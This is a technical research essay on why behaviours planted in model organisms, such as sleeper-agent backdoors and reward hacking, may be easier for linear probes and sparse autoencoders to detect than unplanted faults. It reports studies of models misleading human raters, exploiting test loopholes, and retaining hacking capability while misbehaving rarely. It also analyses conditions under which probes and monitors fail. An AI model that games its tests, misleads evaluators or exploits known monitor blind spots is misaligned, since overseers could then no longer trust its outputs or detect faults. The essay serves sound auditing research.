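Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, describe the competition for room as a budget. They define the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i=\frac{(w_i\cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2}.$$

Capacity is 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others and ½ for each member of an equal and opposite pair. The capacities of all the features add up to at most the number of dimensions. At the lowest loss, giving slightly more capacity to any feature that shares a dimension would reduce the loss at the same rate, $\lambda$. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity would still reduce the loss faster than $\lambda$ just before its capacity reaches 1, and it gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss more slowly than $\lambda$.

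They solve this exactly for a network with squared units, in which feature $i$ has importance $v_i$ and all features have mean zero and the same variance. Feature $i$ gets its own dimension if $v_i>\lambda$, and the network drops it if

$$v_i<\frac{2\lambda}{k-1}.$$

Here $k$ is the kurtosis, which is high for rare features. A feature that is $+a$ or $-a$ on a fraction $p$ of inputs and zero on the rest has $k=1/p$. At $p=0.1\%$, every feature with an importance between 0.2% of $\lambda$ and $\lambda$ shares. If $k$ is 3 or less, none do.

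The same model gives a rough idea of how important a planted feature would have to be. If one feature is $V$ times as important as each of $N-1$ others, and all of them compete for $D$ dimensions, it is certain of its own dimension once

$$V\ge\frac{N-1}{D-1}.$$

For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 24. The texts researchers use to plant a behaviour are mostly about that behaviour, so on those texts it could easily be 24 times as important as a typical natural feature.

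Frequency helps in other toy models too. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that more frequent features tended to have longer vectors. Elhage and colleagues stored five equal features in two dimensions, and the features formed a regular pentagon. When one feature became active more often, the others moved away from it.

This suggests that a planted feature, which is both important and frequent in its training data, should have a long vector whose direction overlaps very little with those of other features.

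### The noise on a readout

To see how much a private direction is worth, suppose $N=100{,}000$ natural features lie in random directions in $d=4{,}096$ dimensions. Each is active on a fraction $p=0.1\%$ of tokens, where it adds a vector of length 1. One further feature adds a vector of length $A$ along the direction $u$. With $y=1$ where it is active and $y=0$ elsewhere, the readout is

$$h\cdot u=Ay+\sum_j x_j\,(w_j\cdot u).$$

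The squared overlap between two random directions averages $1/d$. About $Np=100$ features are active on a typical token, so the interference has variance $Np/d=100/4096$ and a standard deviation of about 0.16. The last column below uses a threshold halfway between 0 and $A$.

| Size of the feature | Size divided by noise | Tokens on the wrong side of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 17% |
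| 1 | 6.4 | 0.07% |
| 3 | 19 | practically none |

False alarms are a bigger problem when the feature is rare. If a feature of size 0.3 is active on 0.1% of tokens, a probe with a 17% error rate raises about 200 false alarms for every correct detection.

The large feature reaches a ratio of 19 to 1 without a private direction because it is ten times as large as the small one, with the same overlaps. For a feature of size 0.3 to reach that ratio through a more private direction, training would have to reduce the variance of the interference by a factor of 100. A planted concept might therefore be easy to read because it is large or because its direction is private, but the low-interference explanation depends only on privacy.

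The model would have enough room to keep a direction free of natural features. Doing so for one direction would leave those features 4,095 dimensions and raise their interference variance by about 0.02%. Even clearing 1,000 directions would raise the standard deviation only from 0.16 to 0.18. However, the best arrangement of 100,000 equal natural features would reduce the average standard deviation only from 0.156 to 0.153, according to a lower bound that Shi and colleagues review.

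The calculation makes several assumptions that may not hold in a real model:

- The features are active independently. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that correlated features can instead lie so that their interference reinforces the signal. A concept that usually occurs with related ones may then be easier to read, but harder to tell apart from them.
- The natural features are equally large and equally common. In a real model a few common features probably cause much of the noise, and a labelled probe can tilt its direction away from them.
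- The readout is linear. By formulas in the same survey, a linear readout that must handle any combination of 100 active features needs a width that grows roughly with $100^2=10{,}000$. A decoder that knows the directions and searches for the sparsest explanation needs on the order of $100\ln(1000)\approx700$. (Both figures leave out constants.) Interference may therefore defeat a linear probe even though the activation still contains the information.
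- The number of features and their sizes are invented. Nobody knows how many features a language model stores, and Shi and colleagues note that even 30 million entries in sparse autoencoders would not establish 30 million features.

### What narrow data leaves out

The toy networks start from random weights and are trained on every feature throughout. Fine-tuning starts from a model whose dimensions are already in use, and a narrow dataset activates only some of the model's features. An overlap between the planted direction and a natural feature raises the loss only if it causes errors on the fine-tuning data. A corpus about cake baking may never activate the features for tax law, so fine-tuning on it may not push the planted direction away from them.

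Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, analyse a simple model of what happens to old features when training moves to a new task. Feature $i$ has activation $f_i$ and vector $\phi_i$, and a readout vector $r$ predicts the target $t$ as

$$\hat t=r\cdot\sum_i f_i\,\phi_i.$$

A step of size $\eta$ on the new task changes each feature vector by

$$\Delta\phi_i=\eta\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[t f_i]-\sum_j (r\cdot\phi_j)\,\mathbb{E}[f_if_j]\Bigr)\,r.$$

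If feature $i$ never occurs in the new data, both terms are zero and its vector does not change. If the planted feature is the only active one, its vector moves along $r$ until the readout predicts the target as well as it can. The update does not depend on how much $\phi_i$ overlaps with the absent features, so if $r$ points partly along one of them, the planted feature's vector will grow in that direction too.

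The result is a planted direction that is large but overlaps with others, which one might call unpunished interference. Suppose the planted vector has length 3, a natural one has length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.5. Leaving all other features aside, their capacities are

$$C_P=\frac{81}{81+2.25}\approx0.97,\qquad C_N=\frac{1}{1+2.25}\approx0.31.$$

By this measure, the planted feature has a dimension almost to itself because its vector is long, even though it lies only 60 degrees from its neighbour. With both vectors rescaled to length 1, each has a capacity of 0.8, so Masip and colleagues also report capacities after rescaling.

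The overlap does much more harm to the natural feature. An active planted feature adds 1.5 to the natural feature's reading, more than the natural feature itself would, while an active natural feature adds only 0.5 to a planted reading of 3. So the planted feature can remain easy to read when the natural one can no longer be read reliably.

A planted feature causes this damage only if it is active and its overlap with another feature is unusually large. A trigger that never appears in ordinary text causes no such damage there, whereas a constant shift that runs partly along an existing feature could cause errors in later layers on every text. At a typical random cosine of 1/64, a planted feature of size 3 adds about 0.05 to another feature's reading, much less than the existing noise of 0.16. Random overlaps alone would therefore leave most natural features nearly unharmed.

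### How the two would look to an auditor

A large planted concept is easy to probe on texts like the training data if its interference with other features is either low or not penalized in training. The two cases differ on ordinary text. With low interference, a threshold fitted on planted examples should still work. But if the planted direction overlaps heavily with, say, a feature for recipes, the probe will give higher readings on every recipe, even without the planted concept. A large planted feature can tolerate some of this, so accuracy may not show the difference. The spread of the readings among texts without the concept would be a more sensitive measure.

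A sparse autoencoder trained on the original model has no entry for a new direction that no other feature shares, so the planted concept should mostly end up in the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If training does not penalize interference, the planted direction can overlap with those of natural features, and their entries should respond to the planted concept. In the example with a cosine of 0.5, the natural feature's entry would receive an input of 1.5 from the planted feature alone.

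An autoencoder trained on the fine-tuned model could learn a separate entry for the planted concept, but only if the concept occurs often enough in the autoencoder's training texts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether autoencoders could recover 3,200 known directions from artificial activations in 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time. Shi and colleagues report that when all directions were equally frequent, two common autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance, yet only three of the true directions had a close match in the dictionary. When some directions were much more frequent than others, the designs found 7 to 9% of them, almost all among the most frequent.

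These results suggest that frequency matters at least as much as privacy for a sparse autoencoder. Even if a planted concept has a large and perfectly private direction, an autoencoder trained on ordinary text in which the concept almost never occurs gains little by giving it an entry. This could partly explain why only one of twelve model organisms scored clearly above noise in Szablewski and colleagues' main test of sparse autoencoders. Crowding is not always an obstacle, though, because another design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions when all were equally frequent.

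*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a more realistic benchmark, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, about 21 per dimension. Some of the features are correlated or arranged in hierarchies. One type of autoencoder, which selects entries by matching pursuit, used the interference between features to improve its reconstructions without learning the true features. So good reconstruction of a planted concept would not show that the autoencoder has isolated it.

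The scores can also mislead. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) built a perfect reference autoencoder that contains 4,096 of the benchmark's true directions and returns their exact values. Shi and colleagues report that one standard score for how well an autoencoder separates concepts ranked this reference below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. Someone comparing planted with natural concepts should first check that a correct answer scores well.

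Natural features can also be easy for a probe to read, as the Othello board was. Shi and colleagues report that in a transformer trained on chess transcripts, linear probes for properties of the board scored 0.98, while the best sparse autoencoders scored 0.48 on the same measure. Interference evidently doesn't make every natural feature hard to read linearly, and giving concepts like these private directions could hardly improve a probe's accuracy.

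The two accounts also imply different effects on general ability. If interference is low, planting a single concept should do little damage, because clearing one direction barely affects the other features. But if there is interference that training doesn't penalize, planting should damage the features that overlap most with the planted one. Some model organisms do lose general ability, as the *Pando* models did, but an overall benchmark score can't show whether overlap is responsible.

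### Superposition under later training

No one seems to have measured the interference on planted and natural concepts side by side. The closest evidence comes from research on forgetting.

Masip and colleagues trained their simple model on five tasks in a row. When each task had its own features, the model forgot little, as the formula predicts. It forgot most when every feature was active in every task but only a few mattered for each. The vectors for old features then became shorter and overlapped more. Documents about cake baking fall somewhere between these cases. They activate features for grammar, which the model still needs, but not those for tax law. On this account, the features most at risk are those that the documents activate but that the model doesn't need for that text.

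Training a deeper network can still damage absent features, because several features depend on the same weights. After Masip and colleagues added layers to their encoder, the model forgot some of the old tasks even when the tasks had separate features. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, can also make unused features fade.

Masip and colleagues' experiment on an image model gives less support to overlap as the cause of damage. They trained a vision transformer on ten kinds of object, two at a time, and followed the five most important features of each task. Accuracy on old tasks fell although the features' rescaled capacities stayed largely stable. They then rebuilt the old classifiers from the features' new directions, which should have restored accuracy if the directions had only moved. Accuracy recovered for the first task but barely for the others, so they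 attribute the loss mainly to fading. They call the results preliminary, and overlap was higher in a second version of the experiment. All the features also remained active in later tasks, whereas most features would not be active in a narrow text corpus.

How much a feature fades as a model learns new tasks seems to depend on the feature's strength. Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, used artificial data with known features and measured each feature's strength by the length of the vector it produced on its own. Overlap between features generally rose as tasks were added, even though training also replayed old examples. Features that were both weak and heavily overlapped faded most, while strong ones faded less. If language models behave the same way, planting a concept harms faint natural features first. The planted concept could then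 seem easier to find partly because planting weakened the natural ones, so a fair comparison should also measure natural concepts in the model before planting.

Emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning provides more direct evidence of overlap. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues argue in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* that amplifying the target feature also strengthens nearby harmful features in proportion to their similarity to it. They derive this from the gradient and test it on several language models. Geometrically, if fine-tuning adds a vector of length $\delta$ along $u$, the reading along another direction $w_j$ rises by $\delta\,(u\cdot w_j)$.

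*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after fine-tuning, and found several features for misaligned characters. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that these features were among those whose activation rose most after training on bad advice, and that they helped cause the misaligned behaviour.

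These findings fit interference that training did not penalize better than they fit a new direction that no other feature shares. But the overlap may reflect a real association. Bad advice and malicious characters probably occur together in pre-training text, so a model may have learned to store them close together. To show that crowding is the cause, researchers would have to find that fine-tuning also strengthens nearby features with unrelated meanings.

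A simpler possibility is that fine-tuning mostly pushes activations along a direction the model already had, as Wang, Engels and colleagues suggested for their adapters. The planted concept would then keep all of that direction's old overlaps, and only its size would change.

### Is the planted direction quiet?

Researchers can measure interference without knowing what the other features are. They would estimate the planted direction $u$ from labelled examples, collect ordinary texts without the concept, and compare the variance along $u$ in the two models:

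$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}\cdot u)}{\operatorname{Var}(h^{\text{base}}\cdot u)}.$$

$\rho$ should be well below 1 if training moved other features away from $u$, and close to 1 if it left them in place. Training could also have picked a direction that already had low variance, so the researchers should compare the variance along $u$ in the base model with the variance along the directions of natural concepts. The low-interference explanation fails if the variance along $u$ is no lower than the variance along those directions in either model.

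To separate size from privacy, they could shrink the planted signal and leave the noise alone. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. On texts with the concept, they would replace each activation with

$$h'=h-(1-s)\,\Delta,$$

and choose $s$ so that the remaining signal is as large as that of a natural concept. (Rescaling the whole component along $u$ would shrink the interference by the same factor.) If a probe fitted to the altered activations does no better than one for the natural concept, size explains the advantage. If it still does better, the planted direction really is less noisy.

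Measuring the damage requires labelled natural concepts with different amounts of overlap with $u$. For each concept, researchers would test the original model's probe on the fine-tuned model, then fit a new probe. If only the old probe fails, the concept has moved but remains readable. If the new probe also does worse, the concept has become weaker or is subject to more interference. If the damage comes from interference that the training loss doesn't penalise, it should increase with overlap and be worst on texts where the planted concept is active. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data should reduce both the overlap and the damage, because the training loss would then penalise them.

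### Planting many concepts at once

A model has plenty of room to represent a single planted concept, but thousands would have to compete for it. The closest existing work is on editing many facts one after another. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) attributes the failure of long series of edits to interference that accumulates across edits and depends on how much the facts' representations overlap. If the representations were all at right angles to one another, edits would not disturb other facts.

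A simple linear memory shows how quickly the disturbance could grow. Suppose edit $e$ adds $v_ek_e^\top$ to a weight matrix, where the unit vector $k_e$ is the input for that fact and $v_e$ is the correction. On the input $k_o$ for another fact, the edits add

$$\sum_e (k_e\cdot k_o)\,v_e.$$

If the inputs and corrections point in random directions and the corrections are equally long, $T$ edits in $d$ dimensions produce a disturbance of about $\sqrt{T/d}$ times the length of one correction. In 4,096 dimensions, the disturbance is about 10% of that length after 41 edits and 100% after 4,096.

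Researchers could produce interference without planting thousands of concepts if they limited the available directions. A rank-64 adapter on one matrix can write in only 64 independent directions. If 1,000 planted concepts lie in random directions within that space, the typical cosine between two of them is 1/8. When every concept has size 3 and one other is active, the noise on a readout rises from 0.16 to about 0.41, which lowers the signal-to-noise ratio from 19 to 1 to about 7 to 1. With ten others active, the ratio is about 2.5 to 1. Size no longer protects any planted concept from the others because they are all equally large.

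To test whether planted concepts are easy to read because their representations overlap little, an experiment would plant the same 1,000 concepts with adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 and train until the behaviours are equally strong. Some training texts should contain several concepts at once, so that overlaps affect the loss. If the explanation is right, a labelled probe should do worse as the rank falls. If the probe does equally well at every rank even though the measured overlaps grow, something else makes the concepts easy to read.

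## Information a model was trained to encode and information merely present

A planted concept may be easier to read than an arbitrary property of the input only because training rewarded the model for encoding it. Several experiments directly compare information that models were rewarded for encoding with information that they were not.

### Image features before and after training

The cleanest comparison comes from image classifiers. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated pictures of objects that varied in shape, texture and colour, and trained each network to name only one of these features. They then fitted linear probes for all three features to the upper layers of the trained networks and of untrained, randomly initialised ones.

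The untrained networks already carried a lot of information. A probe could read colour perfectly from one network's last convolutional layer. In another dataset, each picture showed a large letter made of copies of a small one, and probes on the same layer identified either letter more than 60% of the time, where chance was 4.3%. Training a network to name a feature made that feature easier to read, unless probes could already read it perfectly. Training it to name a different feature usually made the first one harder to read than in the untrained network, though probes still identified it at well above chance.

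Training therefore makes the planted concept easier to read and other concepts harder to read. If a researcher compares a planted concept with an arbitrary one in the same fine-tuned model, some of the difference may come from damage to the arbitrary concept. The researcher could measure that damage by also reading the arbitrary concept in the original model.

A feature does not automatically become readable because it correlates with the one training rewards. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the networks represented colour almost perfectly and shape much less well, in some layers worse than before training. The feature they represented better was the one that had been easier to read in the untrained network. If a planted concept has a simpler correlate in its training data, such as a particular phrase or format, the model could likewise represent the correlate better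 than the concept, and a probe would then find the correlate.

Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with 32 binary inputs is more relevant to auditing. Half of the inputs determined an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other half determined a hard feature, an exclusive-or, which no single linear layer can compute. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did. When the easy feature matched only 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard one.

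Probes could decode the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for the task, but they could decode the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. Nonlinear probes did little better. A probe could still recover a single input from the hard half with about 80% accuracy, so the network had retained information about the hard feature's inputs without combining them.

How much a probe benefits from the model being trained to encode a feature thus depends on how much computation the feature needs. An object's colour can be read almost directly from the pixels, so a network's activations contain it whether or not the network was trained to report it. Whether a program contains a subtle bug is surely more like the exclusive-or, which the network has to compute. If training never rewarded a model for working that out, there may be nothing for a probe to find.

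### Properties the task never needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, ran a similar test on language. They trained small networks that turn sentences into vectors, and used these vectors to judge whether one sentence follows from another. To make tense useless for this task, they kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. For comparison, they trained the same networks on a random sample of the same size, in which tense varied. They also built datasets in which every subject, or every object, was singular.

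They then probed for each property on new sentences. These are the accuracies for one of the four networks, where guessing would give 50%:

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varied | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Random word vectors, property varied | Random word vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
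| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Making the property useless changed probe accuracy by less than one percentage point here, and by less than three in any of the four networks. Starting from random word vectors lowered it by 10 to 20 points. That drop is more than half of the above-chance accuracy for tense, and between a third and a half for the other two properties. A considerable part of what the probes found therefore came from the earlier training that produced the word vectors. That training involves predicting which words occur together, and tense is useful for this.

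Similarly, information in a fine-tuned language model that is unrelated to the fine-tuning may look incidental, but pre-training may have heavily rewarded the model for encoding it. A planted concept can then compete with natural concepts that received far more training.

However, neither version of the task used tense as a label, so the comparison is between training in which tense might have helped a little and training in which it could not help at all. It shows that information can be easy to read even when training did not reward it, but a network trained to report tense might have done much better than 83%.

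An artificial version of the task ruled out earlier training as the source of the information. The networks had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a *c* at random into half of the strings. A probe detected the *c* with accuracy well above chance, although it had no bearing on the answer. In networks with smaller vectors, the probe was less accurate, but accuracy on the task stayed the same. Networks apparently keep irrelevant information when their vectors have room to spare, and the vectors in large language models are thousands of numbers long.

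This fits with the image experiments if what matters is how hard a property is to compute. Detecting a *c* is easy, and so is detecting tense given good word vectors. Neither result suggests that a model would compute a complex property for no reason.

A naturally learned behaviour depends on information that the model has to encode. A model that reliably flatters its users, for example, has to compute something about what they want to hear, because its output depends on it. But the model need not encode facts *about* the behaviour. It could give a flattering answer without representing anywhere that the answer is false.

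### Truth in "quirky" models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether probes can recover the truth when a model's output is wrong. They fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. The training data gave the correct answer when the prompt mentioned Alice and the answer from a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. In the addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

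The researchers fitted linear probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. They scored each probe by the share of the performance gap it recovered,

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{AUROC}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. A probe that still tracked the truth in Bob's prompts would score 100%, and one that tracked Bob's answers instead would score about zero.

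The best probe recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers fitted probes only on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest. The best probe then had an AUROC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and recovered 75% of the gap. The result varied by subject, from 40% on science questions to 92% on the sentiment of reviews. On two of the datasets, the models had barely learned Bob's rule, so the floor and ceiling were too close for the score to mean much. Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output.

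These results are encouraging for detecting falsehoods, but truth was itself a planted label in these models. When Alice's name was in the prompt, fine-tuning rewarded the model for working out the correct answer to the same kind of question the researchers later probed it on. If the model then worked out the correct answer whichever name appeared, and used the name only to choose between two answers, the probes would succeed even if pre-training had left no representation of truth that a probe could read.

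The reverse experiment supports this reading. Mallen and colleagues fitted probes to Bob's wrong answers in his prompts and applied them to Alice's prompts, and those probes did not switch to the model's output either. Tracking whether the first digit of a sum is one too high would not have helped the model in pre-training, so fine-tuning presumably created at least some of these representations and made them available in prompts with either name.

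Pre-training must have contributed something, since most of the questions cover topics that appear in ordinary text. To find out how much, researchers could fine-tune a copy of the model only on Bob's wrong answers. If probes for the truth still worked on that copy, its representation of the truth would not depend on Alice's labels.

Training a model on labels did not make the truth stand out in a search without labels, contrary to what the high-variance explanation would predict. One method that uses no labels takes the difference between the activations for the two possible answers to each question, and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. It recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when fitted on Alice's easy ones, but only 36% when fitted on all the questions. Truth, Bob's rule and the model's actual output all vary in the full set, and the method cannot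 pick out the one the researcher wants.

Mallen and colleagues also repeated the hard test on fully fine-tuned models. The best probe recovered 69% of the gap with full fine-tuning and 76% with LoRA. The low-rank explanation predicts a higher figure with LoRA, but the difference is small, and one of the unlabelled methods did better with full fine-tuning. The difference may instead arise because LoRA disturbs the model's existing representations less.

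### The sleeper-agent probe on wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known direct comparison of a planted fault with an unplanted one. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with an automated substitute for human raters. Wen and colleagues applied it to one model that answers questions about long stories and another that writes programs. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

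Training made the models more convincing without making them noticeably more correct. Students who had ten minutes to check each program accepted 30% of the wrong programs the models wrote before training and 48% of those they wrote after it. For the question-answering models, the share of wrong answers accepted rose by about 24 percentage points. Nobody had shown the models examples of misleading answers, so Wen and colleagues classed the behaviour as unintended.

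They then tried the probe that Anthropic had used to detect its sleeper agents with an AUROC of 99.3%. To give it a better chance, they replaced the projection onto one direction with a small neural network, searched over layers and training settings, and reported the best result. The probe again worked well on a sleeper agent, but on their own model it was "not much better than random guessing". They concluded that faults researchers induce on purpose are a poor benchmark for methods meant to detect unintended ones.

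Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the behaviour was unintended in any useful sense. They found what they call major bugs in the training code. In the question-answering experiments, the reward model was not given the story, so it could reward plausibility but not correctness. The model being trained received a version of the story so short that it lacked the information needed to answer almost nine in ten questions. With the full story, a newer base model and some changes to the prompts, training raised accuracy from about 50% to over 70%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

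The original team replied that hurried human judges also lack information, that many training pipelines cut texts short, and that they had never explicitly rewarded deception. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a model organism, but a weaker one of the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect.

The corrected experiment does not directly test the probing result, because Chandna and colleagues corrected one question-answering experiment and did not repeat the probe test. Wen and colleagues describe that test in terms of correct and incorrect programs, which suggests that they ran it on the programming model. The training code for that model also had faults. It cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers. But Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment, and they doubt that these faults explain most of its effect.

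A more basic problem is that a probe can only detect what a model represents. A sleeper agent that writes insecure code in response to a trigger must represent the trigger in some form. A model that writes a wrong program may simply have made a mistake. Suppose its activations mark a share $k$ of its wrong programs as wrong, and otherwise look the same for wrong programs and right ones. Even a perfect probe then reaches only

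$$\text{AUROC}=k\cdot 1+(1-k)\cdot\tfrac12=\frac{1+k}{2}.$$

If the model's activations mark only one wrong program in ten, the highest possible score is 0.55, which would look like chance. The faults in the training code make this explanation more plausible, because a model that never saw the end of a problem description cannot represent that its program violates a condition stated there.

The probe also has to detect different things in the two tests. For the sleeper agent, the prompt determines whether the model will misbehave, and the prompts that lead to misbehavior all contain the same trigger. Programs can be wrong in many unrelated ways, and the prompt doesn't determine whether the model will write a wrong one. The probe might also have failed on a model deliberately trained to write faulty programs without a trigger.

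So Wen and colleagues' warning holds up against the critique only in a narrow form: a near-perfect score on sleeper agents does not show that a probe can detect wrong answers in general. To show that planting made the difference, they would have had to establish that the model represented the unplanted fault at all, for instance by training a probe on many of the model's own right and wrong programs.

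### Reward hacking that nobody demonstrated

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) comes closer to establishing this. It studies reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. The researchers trained code-writing models by reinforcement learning on an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. For example, a program could pass by returning an object that counts as equal to any correct answer. The researchers left the loopholes open on purpose, but the models saw only the programming problems and had to discover the loopholes themselves, so the fault is partly planted and partly natural.

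In the main model, with 14 billion parameters, hacking became frequent after about 164 training steps and eventually accounted for nearly 65% of solutions.

To look for internal signs of it, the researchers used a fixed set of problems with proposed solutions, some of which were hacks. They asked the model whether each solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and what loophole it might use. Two other language models scored the replies from 0 to 5. For each question, the researchers subtracted the average activation before low-scoring replies from the average before high-scoring ones, and used the difference as a probe.

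The three probes had AUROCs of 0.86, 0.90 and 0.85 on new examples. They did only slightly worse on a loophole left out of their training data, and probes fitted to shuffled labels were near chance. The same directions showed a signal in earlier versions of the model, at about steps 22, 43 and 96, long before hacking became frequent. Removing all three directions from the activations lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points and hardly affected ordinary coding accuracy, though more of the model's programs failed even the flawed tests.

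An unplanted fault can evidently leave a linear trace that also affects behaviour. The scores are lower than the sleeper-agent probe's 99.3%, even though the researchers had many labelled examples instead of two sentences. This difference can't simply be credited to planting, because the probes predict different things. Beigi and colleagues' probes predict how other models will score the model's upcoming reply to a question about a solution, not whether the model is about to hack. The solution was also in the prompt, so a probe could partly rely on suspicious code there, though the result for unseen loopholes makes this less of a concern.

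*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) fine-tuned three models on datasets in which between 5% and 90% of the examples demonstrated reward hacking. Its monitor had been trained on models fine-tuned with 0% and 100% such examples. This is a useful test of whether a monitor still works when fewer of the examples demonstrate the planted behaviour. But every hacking model had learned from demonstrations, so the behaviour did not arise by itself, despite the word "emergent" in the title.

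Other methods have also worked on faults that nobody planted, but with more help. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used labelled examples to build their deception probes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had seen Claude Opus 4.6 reply in Russian before their autoencoder helped to explain it. A probe for a planted sleeper-agent backdoor was built from two sentences and needed neither labelled examples nor a known symptom. The main open question is therefore how much more help methods need with unplanted faults than with planted ones.

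Results from Beigi and colleagues also complicate measuring this at equal behaviour strength. When they switched a model that was already hacking to a reward based on the complete tests, hacking fell from 40% of solutions to 3%. Yet on known hacks, the model's replies still showed full awareness of correctness, tests and loophole 73% of the time, against about 15% for an honest baseline. After they restored the flawed tests, hacking became frequent again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Two models can therefore misbehave equally rarely even though one retains nearly everything it needs to misbehave. A comparison matched only on visible behaviour could then pair a planted fault with a natural one that is much stronger inside the model.

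## Experiments that can tell the mechanisms apart

Training a LoRA adapter on documents about one false fact can affect rank, activation shift, variance, location and interference at once. If an auditor then finds the fact more easily than a natural behaviour, there are at least five possible causes. Repeating the run measures the difference more precisely but doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

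Changing one condition at a time can miss causes that depend on each other. For example, rank might matter only when no constant shift reveals the subject. A factorial experiment trains models under every combination of settings, so its results show this dependence.

### Eight ways to plant a behaviour

A manageable version varies three conditions:

- Rank: training changes one weight matrix, either through a rank-1 adapter or with every number in the matrix free to change.
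- Data: the training texts are either all about one subject or about many.
- Readout: during training, a head at a middle layer has to predict whether the text calls for the behaviour. The head is either linear or nonlinear.

This gives eight recipes. Planting three behaviours with each, using five random seeds for each behaviour, takes $8\times3\times5=120$ models. The models can be small, since Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that their training data work on models with half a billion parameters.

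Everything else should stay the same across recipes. All recipes change the same matrix, so location doesn't vary. In every recipe, half of the training texts call for the behaviour, because a rarer label would have less variance. The texts should also come from the same source, because when Szablewski and colleagues planted their submarine habit again with newly generated data, the models were harder to read than the originals, even though the behaviour was about as strong.

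Before the audit, the researchers would remove the heads and check that each setting had its intended effect. If the full-rank updates end up with a stable rank near 1, the experiment hasn't really varied rank. Some combinations may also be hard to achieve. For example, a rank-1 adapter changes the matrix's output only along a single direction, which may leave too little freedom to build a code that only a nonlinear head can read.

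### Reading the scores

The scores in this table are hypothetical. Each is the percentage of audits in which an auditor who doesn't know the behaviour identifies it, averaged over behaviours and seeds.

| | Uniform data, linear head | Uniform data, nonlinear head | Varied data, linear head | Varied data, nonlinear head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 80% | 70% | 40% | 30% |
| Full rank | 76% | 66% | 16% | 6% |

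The main effect of a condition is the average score under one setting minus the average under the other. The four recipes with uniform data average 73% and the four with varied data 23%, so uniform data add 50 points. By the same calculation, rank 1 adds 14 points and a linear head adds 10.

The effect of rank depends on the data (a statistical interaction). Rank 1 adds 4 points when the data are uniform and 24 when they are varied. This is plausibly because the constant shift already reveals the subject when the data are uniform, so a concentrated weight change helps the auditor little. A team that used only uniform data would conclude that rank hardly matters, and one that compared only the 80% recipe with the 6% recipe would find a 74-point gap but couldn't tell what caused it.

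Interactions can also appear because scores can't go above 100% or below zero. A common check is to repeat the calculation with log-odds, which have no such limits. In log-odds, the effect of rank is 0.2 with uniform data and 1.5 with varied data, so the interaction remains.

### How far three behaviours generalise

Seeds and behaviours answer different questions. More seeds show more precisely how a recipe affects these three behaviours, but researchers usually want to know how it affects behaviours in general. Suppose the true effect of uniform data varies between behaviours with a standard deviation of $\sigma_B$, and that measuring it with one seed adds an error of $\sigma_S$. With $B$ behaviours and $S$ seeds, the standard error of the average effect is

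$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_B^2}{B}+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{BS}}.$$

If $\sigma_B$ is 15 points and $\sigma_S$ is 5, three behaviours with five seeds each would need 120 models and give a standard error of 8.8 points. Using fifty seeds per behaviour would lower the error only to 8.7. Fifteen behaviours with one seed each would lower it to 4.1, still with 120 models.

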